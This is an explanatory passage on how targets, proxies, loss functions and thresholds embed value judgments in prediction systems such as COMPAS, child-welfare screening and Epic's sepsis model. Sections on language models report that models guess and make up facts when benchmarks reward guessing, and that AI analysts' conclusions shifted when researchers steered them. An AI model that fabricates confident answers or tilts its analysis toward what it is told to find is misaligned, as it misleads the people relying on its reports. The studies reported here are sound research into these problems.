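One check is for reliability, which means getting similar results when nothing relevant has changed. A New York system that rated teachers by their students' test results gave a respected teacher with more than 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the pay that reached a claimant's account within a month. If someone received a monthly salary of £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29, the system could treat £2,000 as that person's monthly income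 and cut their benefit. Recalculating the income with the month starting on a different day would have exposed the mistake.

A measurement can also be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, so researchers check construct validity too. Jacobs and Wallach treat this as a matter of degree and break it down into several questions. For the care-management system, they include:

- Does the proxy cover the construct and nothing else? Cost reflects access to care as well as illness.
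- Does it vary with something it should not? Only about 18% of the selected patients were Black, which was suspiciously low given the poorer average health of Black Americans.
- Does it predict related facts? Patients with the same predicted cost should have been about equally healthy, but they were not.
- What happens when people use it?

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* is more sceptical of such checks. It argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test, because it reliably measures how much care people use. The two papers may disagree less than this suggests, since cost fails only when somebody says that the construct is need. Jacobs and Wallach's questions could have caught the problem only if the developers had first said what they were trying to measure.

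### Arrests as a proxy for crime

In the hospital study, the researchers could compare cost with diagnoses and laboratory results. Courts have no equivalent record of who has committed a crime. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition leaves out crimes that never led to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

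Suppose 20% of people with a criminal record in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence within two years. Police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest half of these offenders, but only a quarter in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 10% and 5%. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate people in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood as twice as risky, although people in both neighbourhoods reoffend at the same rate.

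Ordinary testing would not reveal this. Passi and Barocas point out that developers cannot tell when a model is wrong if the training and test data contain the same mistakes. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing COMPAS with another tool could give false reassurance if the other tool also relies on arrests.

The definition also counts an arrest for shoplifting the same as one for armed robbery. This would be questionable even if the police caught every offender, because a judge deciding whether to detain someone may care only about violence. Better crime records would correct the gap between neighbourhoods, but someone would still have to decide which crimes justify detention.

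### When earlier help hides the risk

A recorded outcome can be exactly what an agency cares about and still mislead because earlier decisions affected it, a problem called decision dependency. When someone calls a child-welfare hotline in the United States, a worker decides whether to open an investigation, and the family may get help as a result. The agency wants to know how likely another report is within six months if nobody investigates now. But its records also include families who received help, which may have prevented a second report.

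Let X stand for what the agency knows about a family at the time of the call, and let Y be 1 if someone reports the family again and 0 if not. E[Y | X] is the average of Y among past families with the same X, whatever the agency did for them. Y(0) is what would have happened to a family without an investigation, and E[Y(0) | X] is the average of that. Invented numbers for three kinds of families show how far apart the two can be:

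| Main problem | Risk without an investigation, E[Y(0) given X] | Risk after an investigation and help | Share investigated in the past | Recorded rate, E[Y given X] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housing crisis | 60% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Frequent arguments | 30% | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| Parental addiction | 70% | 66% | 50% | 68% |

For families in a housing crisis, the recorded rate is only 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%, because the agency used to help them. A model that learns the recorded rates will rank these families below families with frequent arguments, although families in a housing crisis have twice the risk without an investigation.

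Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, found this pattern in more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They trained an ordinary model on all the calls and a second model only on calls that staff had not investigated. They then looked at the cases in which social workers later removed a child from the home. If the county had investigated only the half of all calls rated riskiest, it would have missed nearly 50% of these cases with the ordinary model and 27% with the second.

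The usual test, which compares predictions with recorded outcomes, would have led the researchers to choose the wrong model. The ordinary model looked better calibrated on this test because earlier help had lowered both its predictions and the outcomes. The researchers therefore also estimated what would have happened to investigated families without an investigation, and the second model did better when judged against those estimates.

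Nobody can check those estimates directly. They depend on the data including everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the risk of another report. If workers heard fear in a caller's voice but did not record it, the second model could be wrong too. Using the removal of a child as a sign of danger also assumes that social workers generally judged danger correctly. A second report is a proxy for harm, since it depends on somebody noticing a problem and calling.

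The fictional hospital will have the same problem if its ward alert works. When doctors reach patients early and prevent their transfer to intensive care, the records will show that those patients stayed well. A new model trained on those records could learn that their symptoms are not dangerous.

### Separating the value judgment from the mistake

The agency in the invented example still has to make a value judgment about whom it wants to find. To find the families with the highest risk when nobody investigates, it should look for parental addiction, where that risk is 70%. To prevent as many further reports as possible, it should look for housing crises, where help lowers the risk by 50 percentage points, compared with 4 for addiction. Coston and colleagues concentrate on the highest-risk families because child-welfare agencies have to respond whenever a child may be in serious danger.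 A job-training program might reasonably prefer the people who would gain most from its course.

Choosing the baseline policy is also a value judgment. A hospital could predict a patient's risk if no one visits tonight, or the risk if nurses check on the patient every four hours as usual. Both are legitimate things to predict, and a model could predict either accurately. Some critics question whether agencies should base such decisions on predictions about individuals at all.

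Suppose an agency wants to find the families who would be at greatest risk if it did not investigate, but its engineers train the model on every recorded outcome, including those of families it did investigate. The model gives families in a housing crisis a 20% risk, when their risk without an investigation is 60%. This is a technical error, whatever anyone thinks about fairness. The engineers can correct it by training on the uninvestigated cases, provided that the necessary assumptions hold. No similar correction can settle whether the agency should instead have looked for the families who would benefit most from an investigation.

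### When an AI system chooses the target

Analysts increasingly use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write the code for predictive models. The LLM may then make the choice that the staff at CarCorp negotiated among themselves. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Jennifer Zhang and Amanda Coston tested whether LLMs detect decision dependency.

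The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic in three settings: child-welfare calls, enrolment in a care-management program, and job training. Each request for Python code described the task and the data and included ten example rows. The researchers wrote seven versions of each request, ranging from one that gave only general background to one that specified the target, the assumption needed to estimate it and the procedure. They sent every version to every model 30 times and collected 9,240 responses in total. They used another LLM to judge whether the code would estimate the outcome without the intervention, and one of the researchers checked samples of its judgments.

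The table gives the share of responses with suitable code for three of the seven versions:

| Information in the request | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General background only | Six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| General background only | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How the intervention affects outcomes and when staff will use the predictions | Six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
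| How the intervention affects outcomes and when staff will use the predictions | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Six older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The high rate for job training may overstate the models' skill. The data come from a famous study that economists have discussed for decades in connection with this problem, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data included those discussions.

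Much of the difficulty behind the low rates lay in what the requests left out. The shortest ones did not specify which risk the agency wanted to predict, so predicting recorded outcomes was a possible reading. The newer models almost always wrote suitable code when the request plainly described how people would use the predictions, even if it did not state the target.

Many responses mentioned the problem without fixing it. When the newer models received only general background, this happened in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of health-care responses and 14% of job-training responses. Of the 86 child-welfare responses that did this, 63 warned that the code would not estimate the outcome without the intervention. One job-training response explained that its model "predicts outcomes under the historical mix of enrollment and non-enrollment". A careful reader would learn from this explanation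 that the code predicts something else, but someone who only ran the code would not. Even careful readers may not object, since expert analysts in an Anthropic trial usually followed preferences that researchers had randomly assigned to their AI agents.

Suitable code could also have the wrong target by using cost as a proxy for need. In the health-care setting, the correct answer was the patient's expected cost without the program, so a response could handle decision dependency perfectly and still rely on this proxy, as did the system that Obermeyer and colleagues examined. Zhang and Coston acknowledge this and did not test whether the models would flag the proxy as a problem.

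Analysts still have choices to make after the target is specified. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts three datasets, each with a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and ran nearly 5,000 analyses. One hypothesis concerned whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Some analyses found that they do and others found the opposite, depending on choices such as which other variables to include and which survey years to combine. The disagreement remained after a separate AI auditor removed analyses with serious flaws.

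The researchers could also steer the conclusions. They told some AI analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for results that would support it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference.

When a question doesn't specify a measure, AI agents can choose different ones and reach opposite conclusions. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund and asked whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it had grown by about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it had fallen by about 5% a year. Both answers can be correct, because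 the price of each share rose. The researchers also asked about the gap between buying and selling prices, which they defined exactly. All 150 agents found that it had narrowed, and by similar amounts.

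## Loss functions: which errors training is told to avoid

A hospital can choose a target, define it exactly and record it without mistakes, and still have to decide what counts as a good prediction. Suppose that five patients with the same illness stayed for 2, 2, 3, 4 and 19 days, and that the hospital must predict a sixth patient's stay with no other information. The best prediction depends on the loss function:

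| Loss function | Penalty | Best prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared loss | The error in days, squared | 6 days (the mean) |
| Absolute loss | The error in days | 3 days (the median) |
| Pinball loss at the 90th percentile | 0.9 for each day too short, 0.1 for each day too long | 19 days |

Predicting 3 days gives errors of 1, 1, 0, 1 and 16 days, or 19 in total, while predicting 6 days gives a total of 26. When the errors are squared, 6 days becomes the better prediction, with a total of 214 compared with 259 for 3 days, because the largest error makes up most of each total. Under the pinball loss, predicting 19 days gives a loss of 6.5 and predicting 4 days gives a loss of 14.

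Each answer is useful to a different person. A manager planning beds for 100 such patients needs the mean, because they will use about 600 bed-days. Planning with the median would provide only half that. But 6 days would mislead a patient who wants to know when they will probably go home, since four of the five left within 4 days. A surgeon who will have to cancel an operation if a bed is still occupied may prefer 19 days, although reserving that long for all 100 patients would take 1,900 bed-days. The pinball loss treats a day too short as nine times as bad as a day too long, and nobody can tell from the records of past stays whether that ratio is right.

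### Cost ratios inside a probability score

For a yes-or-no outcome such as deterioration, squared loss is called the Brier score. The main alternative, log loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If a patient deteriorates after a prediction of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log penalty is 4.6. After a prediction of 0.1%, the Brier penalty is only slightly higher, at 0.998, but the log penalty rises to 6.9.

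Both are strictly proper scoring rules, so a model gets the lowest expected penalty only by giving the true probability. Suppose the woman with pneumonia has a true risk of 32%. The expected Brier penalty for a prediction of q is 0.32(1 − q)² + 0.68q², which is lowest at q = 0.32. Absolute loss is not proper. Its expected penalty is 0.32(1 − q) + 0.68q, or 0.32 + 0.36q, which is lowest at q = 0. A model trained on it would give her a risk of 0%, and anyone whose true risk was above 50% a risk of 100%.

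Proper scoring rules all reward true probabilities, but they aren't neutral, because they differ in how heavily they penalise different departures from the truth. According to the history in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025), Schervish showed in 1989 that each proper score is an average over many yes-or-no decisions that differ in how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative.

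To see how this works, imagine a doctor who visits every patient with a predicted risk above c. Let a wasted visit cost c and a missed patient cost 1 − c. At c = 0.2, missing a patient is four times as bad as a wasted visit. Now add up the costs for doctors with every possible c from 0 to 1, counting each one with a weight of 2. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows that the total is the Brier score:

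- If a patient with a predicted risk of q stays well, every doctor whose c is below q has wasted a visit. The total cost is the integral of 2c from 0 to q, which is q².
- If the patient deteriorates, every doctor whose c is above q has missed it. The total cost is the integral of 2(1 − c) from q to 1, which is (1 − q)².

Replacing the weight of 2 with 1/(c(1 − c)) gives log loss. That weight is about 25 times as large at c = 1% as at c = 50%, so log loss puts far more emphasis on decisions in which one mistake is much worse than the other. Flores and colleagues credit Shen (2005) with interpreting these weights as showing which thresholds matter to the evaluator.

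The Brier score's equal weights are a questionable choice for a ward alert. Half of the weight falls on values of c above 50%, where a wasted visit counts as worse than a missed patient. Assel and colleagues similarly objected in 2017 that the score includes cost ratios no clinician would find plausible. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a chosen range of c, such as 5% to 20%. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) keeps the full range but allows unequal weights. Someone still has to choose the range or the weights, but other people can see the choice.

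Common measures of performance also have cost ratios built in. Accuracy puts all its weight on c = 50%, where both errors count equally. Flores and colleagues used an AI model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them and AUROC at the third, a health conference. David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, AUROC averages over cost ratios with weights that depend on the model's own scores. Comparing two models by AUROC can therefore mean judging them by different cost ratios.

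### When the choice stops mattering

Defenders of neutral prediction can reasonably reply that every strictly proper loss is lowest at the true probabilities, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, training with any of them should lead to the same predictions. The weights affect only how much a model is penalized for departing from the true probabilities, so they make no difference to a model that gives those probabilities. On this view, the choice of a proper loss matters only because real models don't give the true probabilities.

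A small example shows both the force of the reply and its limit. Suppose that 900 patients have 1 point on a warning score and a true risk of 10%, while 100 patients have 10 points and a true risk of 40%. A flexible model can learn the two risks separately and will arrive at 10% and 40% with either loss. But suppose that the hospital wants a formula simple enough to work out at the bedside, in which the risk is a fixed number multiplied by the points. No such formula can fit both groups, and the two losses lead to different compromises:

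| Patients | True risk | Formula trained with squared loss | Formula trained with log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 with 1 point | 10% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| 100 with 10 points | 40% | 45% | 57% |

If doctors visit everyone whose prediction is above 5%, they visit all 1,000 patients when they use the formula trained with log loss, but only 100 when they use the other formula.

Hospitals often use simple formulas, and even a flexible model can lack data where it matters. Among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 0.1%, about one will have the outcome, so the records provide little evidence of whether the risk is 0.1% or 0.2%. The reply is more convincing for common outcomes in large datasets.

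Someone also has to choose between imperfect finished models. Suppose one model predicts a 0.1% risk for patients whose true risk is 2%, another predicts 60% for an equally large group whose true risk is 50%, and both are otherwise correct. The second model's mistake adds about 28 times as much to the expected Brier score as the first's, but the first model's mistake adds about twice as much to the expected log loss. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that such disagreements between proper scores are not uncommon.

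The reply also applies only to losses that have the same ideal answer. A million hospital stays with the same pattern as the first five would still have a mean of 6 days and a median of 3. More data would make both figures more certain but no closer together.

### Counting some people more than others

Engineers can also change which errors matter by giving some cases extra weight. In the fictional hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate. With class weighting, the engineers might count each of these patients nine times during training, so that they matter as much in total as the 900 who stay well. Class weighting is common when an outcome is rare and missing it is harmful.

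Weighting disturbs calibration because the model learns as if more patients deteriorated than actually do. If each patient who deteriorates counts w times, a patient with a true risk of p gets a prediction of wp/(wp + 1 − p). With w = 9 and an average risk of 10%, the model learns as if half the patients deteriorated. A patient with an average risk then gets a prediction of 50%, and the woman with a 32% risk gets 81%.

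Engineers who know the weight can reverse this formula to recover the original risk. Unless they do, a doctor may read 81% as a real probability and then be extra cautious because missing a patient is so serious. The weight already adjusts for that, so the harm of a missed patient is counted twice. In a flexible model, flagging patients who score above 50% with the weight selects the same people as flagging those above 10% without it. A hospital can easily see and change a threshold, but a weight may be visible only in the training code.

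Averaging is another way of deciding whose errors count. Training usually minimises the average loss over all cases, so a group of 900 patients has nine times the influence of a group of 100. Suppose that 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but that 100 of them have an undiagnosed kidney disease. Their true risk is 40%, and everyone else's is 10%. The model has to give all of them the same number, and under squared loss there are at least three defensible choices:

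- 13% minimises the average loss. It is nearly right for the 900 and far too low for the 100.
- 40% minimises the loss of the group with the higher loss. It is exactly right for the 100, but it makes the other 900 look four times as risky as they are.
- 25% makes the harm done by the shared number equal in both groups. To measure that harm, it compares each group's loss with what the group would have had if it had received its own true risk.

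The last two differ because some outcomes are harder to predict than others. Even when the predicted risk is correct, the expected squared loss is 0.24 for a patient with a 40% risk and 0.09 for a patient with a 10% risk. Minimising the worst group's loss therefore favours the group with kidney disease even when its predictions are already better than the other group's. If doctors visit patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, predicting 13% means they visit nobody, and either alternative means they visit everyone.

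A test for kidney disease would remove the conflict, because the model could then estimate each group's risk separately. As with the bedside formula, the dispute over values arises because the model cannot be right about everyone. But the hospital may not be able to test every patient, and until it does, its engineers have to decide which group's prediction errors to reduce.

### Why language models guess

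Developers of large language models make similar choices. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, usually by minimising log loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this would produce some false statements even if every sentence in the collection were true. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will make up at least about 20% of birthdays.

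Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong grading. Developers compete on these scores and train their models to do well on them, so benchmarks affect training even though they are not loss functions.

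Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty that depends on a confidence level t, which the instructions would state. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only when p is greater than t. For a confidence level of 50%, the penalty is 1 point, and for 90% it is 9 points. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

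The penalty sets how many correct answers make up for one wrong one. Kalai and colleagues accept that it should ideally reflect the harm that errors do, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the task and the user. They argue that even an arbitrary penalty would be fair if the instructions stated it, because a model could then adjust its answers. This seems right for testing whether models can follow a stated standard, but it does not tell a hospital what standard to set. A single penalty for all errors also penalizes a wrong birthday as heavily as a wrong dose.

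Developers can also reward honest confidence directly during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes models that give both an answer and a confidence, and are rewarded both for being correct and for being well calibrated. One worry is that a model could get the calibration reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Whether this strategy works depends on the scoring rule, even among strictly proper rules. If the model gets 1 point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty on its confidence, an answer with a chance p of being right earns p² on average, so a likelier answer is always better. With log loss instead, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average, which is worse than the 0 points for a deliberately wrong one.

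### How often the leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that does penalise guessing. It began with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, and models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses 1 point, the penalty that the rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues gives for a confidence level of 50%. When the test came out, a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36.

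The test also produces a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, among those it did not get right. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their maximum effort settings, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the benchmark. The lowest rate on the firm's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

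These rates can change quickly even when accuracy changes little. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. That test used an older set of questions, so the 51% is not directly comparable with the later 59%.

A model can answer wrongly on a large share of the questions it does not get right and still score well, if there are few such questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the main ranking with 67 points. It answers 79% of questions correctly, which implies that it answers about 12% wrongly, or over half of the remainder. With the same penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, an imaginary cautious model that gets 40% right, gets 2% wrong and declines the rest would score 38. If the penalty were 9 points and the answers stayed the same, Fable would score −29 and the cautious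 model 22. Fable might decline more questions if its instructions stated the higher penalty.

The firm also chooses how to weight this test against others in its general ranking of AI models. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%.

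## Thresholds: turning a probability into an alarm or a refusal

The arithmetic that Kalai and colleagues use to work out when a language model should answer also works for deciding when to send a doctor. Take a patient whose risk of deteriorating is p. If the system flags her, there is a chance of 1 − p that the visit is wasted, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If the system does not flag her, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Flagging her is better when

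p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

and solving for p gives the best threshold:

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold t depends only on how bad missing a patient is relative to a wasted visit. If missing a patient is nine times as bad, t is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

C_FN covers only the harm that a visit would have prevented, so the threshold depends partly on medical facts. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of the people who take it. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, then among people with a 10% risk it prevents as many heart attacks as it causes side effects. Treating anyone below 10% would do more harm than good. If the drug cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. A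 clinical trial can measure how well the drug works, but not whether the side effect is exactly as bad as a heart attack, which the calculation also assumes.

### Reading a threshold backwards

By the same formula, a threshold t is right for someone who thinks a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is 9 for a threshold of 10% and about 2.3 for a threshold of 30%.

A threshold of 50% treats a false alarm as being as bad as a missed case. Much machine-learning software uses this threshold by default to turn a probability into a yes or no, and it looks neutral because it is in the middle. A hospital that keeps the default on a ward acts as if a doctor's unnecessary visit were as bad as leaving a deteriorating patient unattended, which hardly anyone believes.

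The threshold also depends on whose costs go into the formula. Suppose a bank earns £1,000 on a loan that the customer repays and loses £6,000 on one that the customer doesn't. Here a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid. If the bank counts only its own money, it should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 1,000/7,000, or about 14%. Now suppose that each false positive also loses the applicant £2,000, perhaps because they cannot buy a car and have to turn down a job. Including that loss raises the threshold to 3,000/9,000, or about 33%. (This ignores any harm that a default does to the borrower.) An applicant with a 20% risk of default would be refused under the first threshold but get the loan under the second, even though the prediction is the same.

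A threshold implies how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, and that ratio may differ from what the people who chose the threshold had in mind. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department where an earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it. To avoid the same problem with the new alert, the team chose a cut-off of 0.05 and accepted that it would find 76% of cases instead of the planned 80%. If the model's probabilities were calibrated, that cut-off still treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, though the team may never have thought of the choice as a ratio.

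### Comparing two thresholds

Suppose that the fictional hospital updates its ward alert and tests two thresholds on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 deteriorate:

| Threshold | Deteriorating patients flagged | Deteriorating patients missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 85 | 15 | 250 |
| 30% | 55 | 45 | 60 |

To compare them, the hospital has to put misses and false alarms on one scale. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to do this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure, net benefit, counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives at an exchange rate set by the cost ratio:

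net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and N is the number of patients. The t here stands for the cost ratio of whoever is making the comparison, so the hospital can judge both options by the same t:

| How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm | Net benefit of flagging at 10% | Net benefit of flagging at 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 to 1 (t = 10%) | 0.085 − 0.250 × 1/9 = 0.057 | 0.055 − 0.060 × 1/9 = 0.048 |
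| 7 to 3 (t = 30%) | 0.085 − 0.250 × 3/7 = −0.022 | 0.055 − 0.060 × 3/7 = 0.029 |

A net benefit of 0.057 is as good as finding 57 deteriorating patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. A negative net benefit means the hospital would be better off without the alert. The lower threshold is the better choice for someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but it does more harm than good for someone who puts the ratio at 7 to 3.

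People can agree on a threshold without agreeing on exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Lowering the threshold from 30% to 10% finds 30 more patients but adds 190 false alarms, or about 6.3 for each extra patient found. A nurse who thinks a miss is eight times as bad as a false alarm and a doctor who thinks it is 20 times as bad should therefore both prefer 10%. Visiting all 1,000 patients would find the last 15 but add 650 more false alarms, so it would be better only for someone who thinks a miss is more than 43 times as bad.

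A decision curve shows this for every ratio at once by plotting net benefit against t, with extra lines for treating everybody and treating nobody. Vickers and colleagues suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference", since t expresses how someone weighs the two errors. Their hypothetical example is a model that predicts aggressive prostate cancer in men who might need a biopsy. The model beats the alternatives unless t is below 2% or 3%, where biopsying every man would be slightly better. Doctors who disagree about how many biopsies are worth doing to find one cancer can still agree that the model is useful.

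*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends plotting a range of exchange rates because the right one is subjective, which is a good argument for keeping the evaluation of a model separate from any one set of values. But somebody still has to choose the range. Vickers and colleagues stop their curve at 20% because they think it would be unreasonable for any patient or doctor to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. Most urologists might agree, but the limit still depends on a judgment about patients' preferences.

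### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that recalculates each patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With a score of 6 or more counted as an alert, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). For each stay it flagged correctly, it flagged about seven without sepsis.

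The threshold of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic replied, in a statement quoted by TechTarget, that the researchers had chosen a threshold that "casts a wide net" and had left out the fine-tuning hospitals need to do before use. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the 67% missed at 6, and a lower one would have raised more false alarms. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model ranked patients too poorly for any threshold to give the hospital both few misses and few false alarms. This part of the dispute was about facts. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the difference in AUROC to how Epic had defined sepsis and its onset, as University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate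 than claimed* reports.

Another part of the disagreement was about values. Both sides cited the same 183 patients, who had sepsis, set off an alert and did not get antibiotics in time. Epic described them as people the model would probably have saved from being overlooked, while the researchers described them as only 7% of the sepsis cases. There were alerts in 6,971 stays, or about 38 stays for each of these patients. Whether 38 interruptions are too many depends on how much harm each one does and how much an earlier alert would have helped.

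The harm done by a false alarm can change while the threshold stays the same. In April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of resources. A false alarm does more harm when every nurse is already busy, so a threshold that suited the hospital in January could be too low by April.

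Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it. To compare them, the researchers found the score at which each system would catch 60% of its sepsis cases:

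| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis (PPV) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 20% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 37 | 25% |

The new model was better everywhere. At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the old model's alarms were correct. A more accurate model leaves hospitals less to disagree about, because it gives them fewer false alarms for the same number of missed cases.

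The table also shows why copying a threshold from elsewhere is risky. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommends a score of 25 for a first evaluation and lets each health system choose its own threshold. A threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more at Emory. The score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability, so nobody can infer a cost ratio from it without local data.

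The rate of false alarms also depends on how a hospital counts them. Tuttle and colleagues applied the threshold of 25 to 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using a version of the model without local adjustments. Counting each stay once, they found six false alerts for every true one. But the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. When the researchers repeatedly checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital willing to accept ten false alarms to find one case would therefore approve or reject this threshold depending on which count it used.

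### New equations, old threshold

In the earlier example of two equally reasonable models, one gave the woman with pneumonia a 32% risk and the other 24%. With a threshold of 30%, she gets a visit only if the hospital happens to use the first model. Something similar has happened to millions of people in the United States with a new set of equations for heart disease.

Statins lower cholesterol and so prevent some heart attacks and strokes. Since 2013, guidelines from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association have used a person's predicted ten-year risk to decide who should take them, and the main threshold was 7.5%. Doctors calculated the risk with the pooled cohort equations, but critics suspected that these overestimated it. In 2023 an American Heart Association group produced the PREVENT equations, which use newer data, add kidney function and leave out race.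 They predict a lower risk for most people.

*Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) estimated what would happen if doctors adopted PREVENT and kept the old thresholds. About 14.3 million fewer adults would be taking statins or have a recommendation to take them. Among those who lost the recommendation, the median estimated risk was 10.4% under the old equations and 5.3% under the new ones, although their health had not changed. Over ten years, the change in statin use would lead to an estimated 77,000 more heart attacks and strokes and 57,800 fewer cases of diabetes, which statins can bring on.

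Better calibration cannot settle whether to keep the 7.5% threshold, because that depends on why the guideline panel chose it. If the panel meant that treatment is worthwhile above a true risk of 7.5%, then many people had been taking statins because their risk was overestimated, and it would be right to stop recommending statins to them. If the panel mainly wanted to treat a certain group of people and used 7.5% to pick them out, it should lower the threshold to match the new equations.

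The projections of Diao, Shi and colleagues assume that statins prevent a quarter of heart attacks and strokes and cause diabetes in 1% of the people who take them. Those assumptions show what is at stake at each threshold:

| Ten-year risk | Heart attacks and strokes prevented per 1,000 people treated | Extra cases of diabetes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5% | 19 | 10 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 10 |
| 3% | 7.5 | 10 |

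Most people would rather have diabetes than a stroke, but they may differ in how strong that preference is and in how much they would mind taking a pill every day for ten years.

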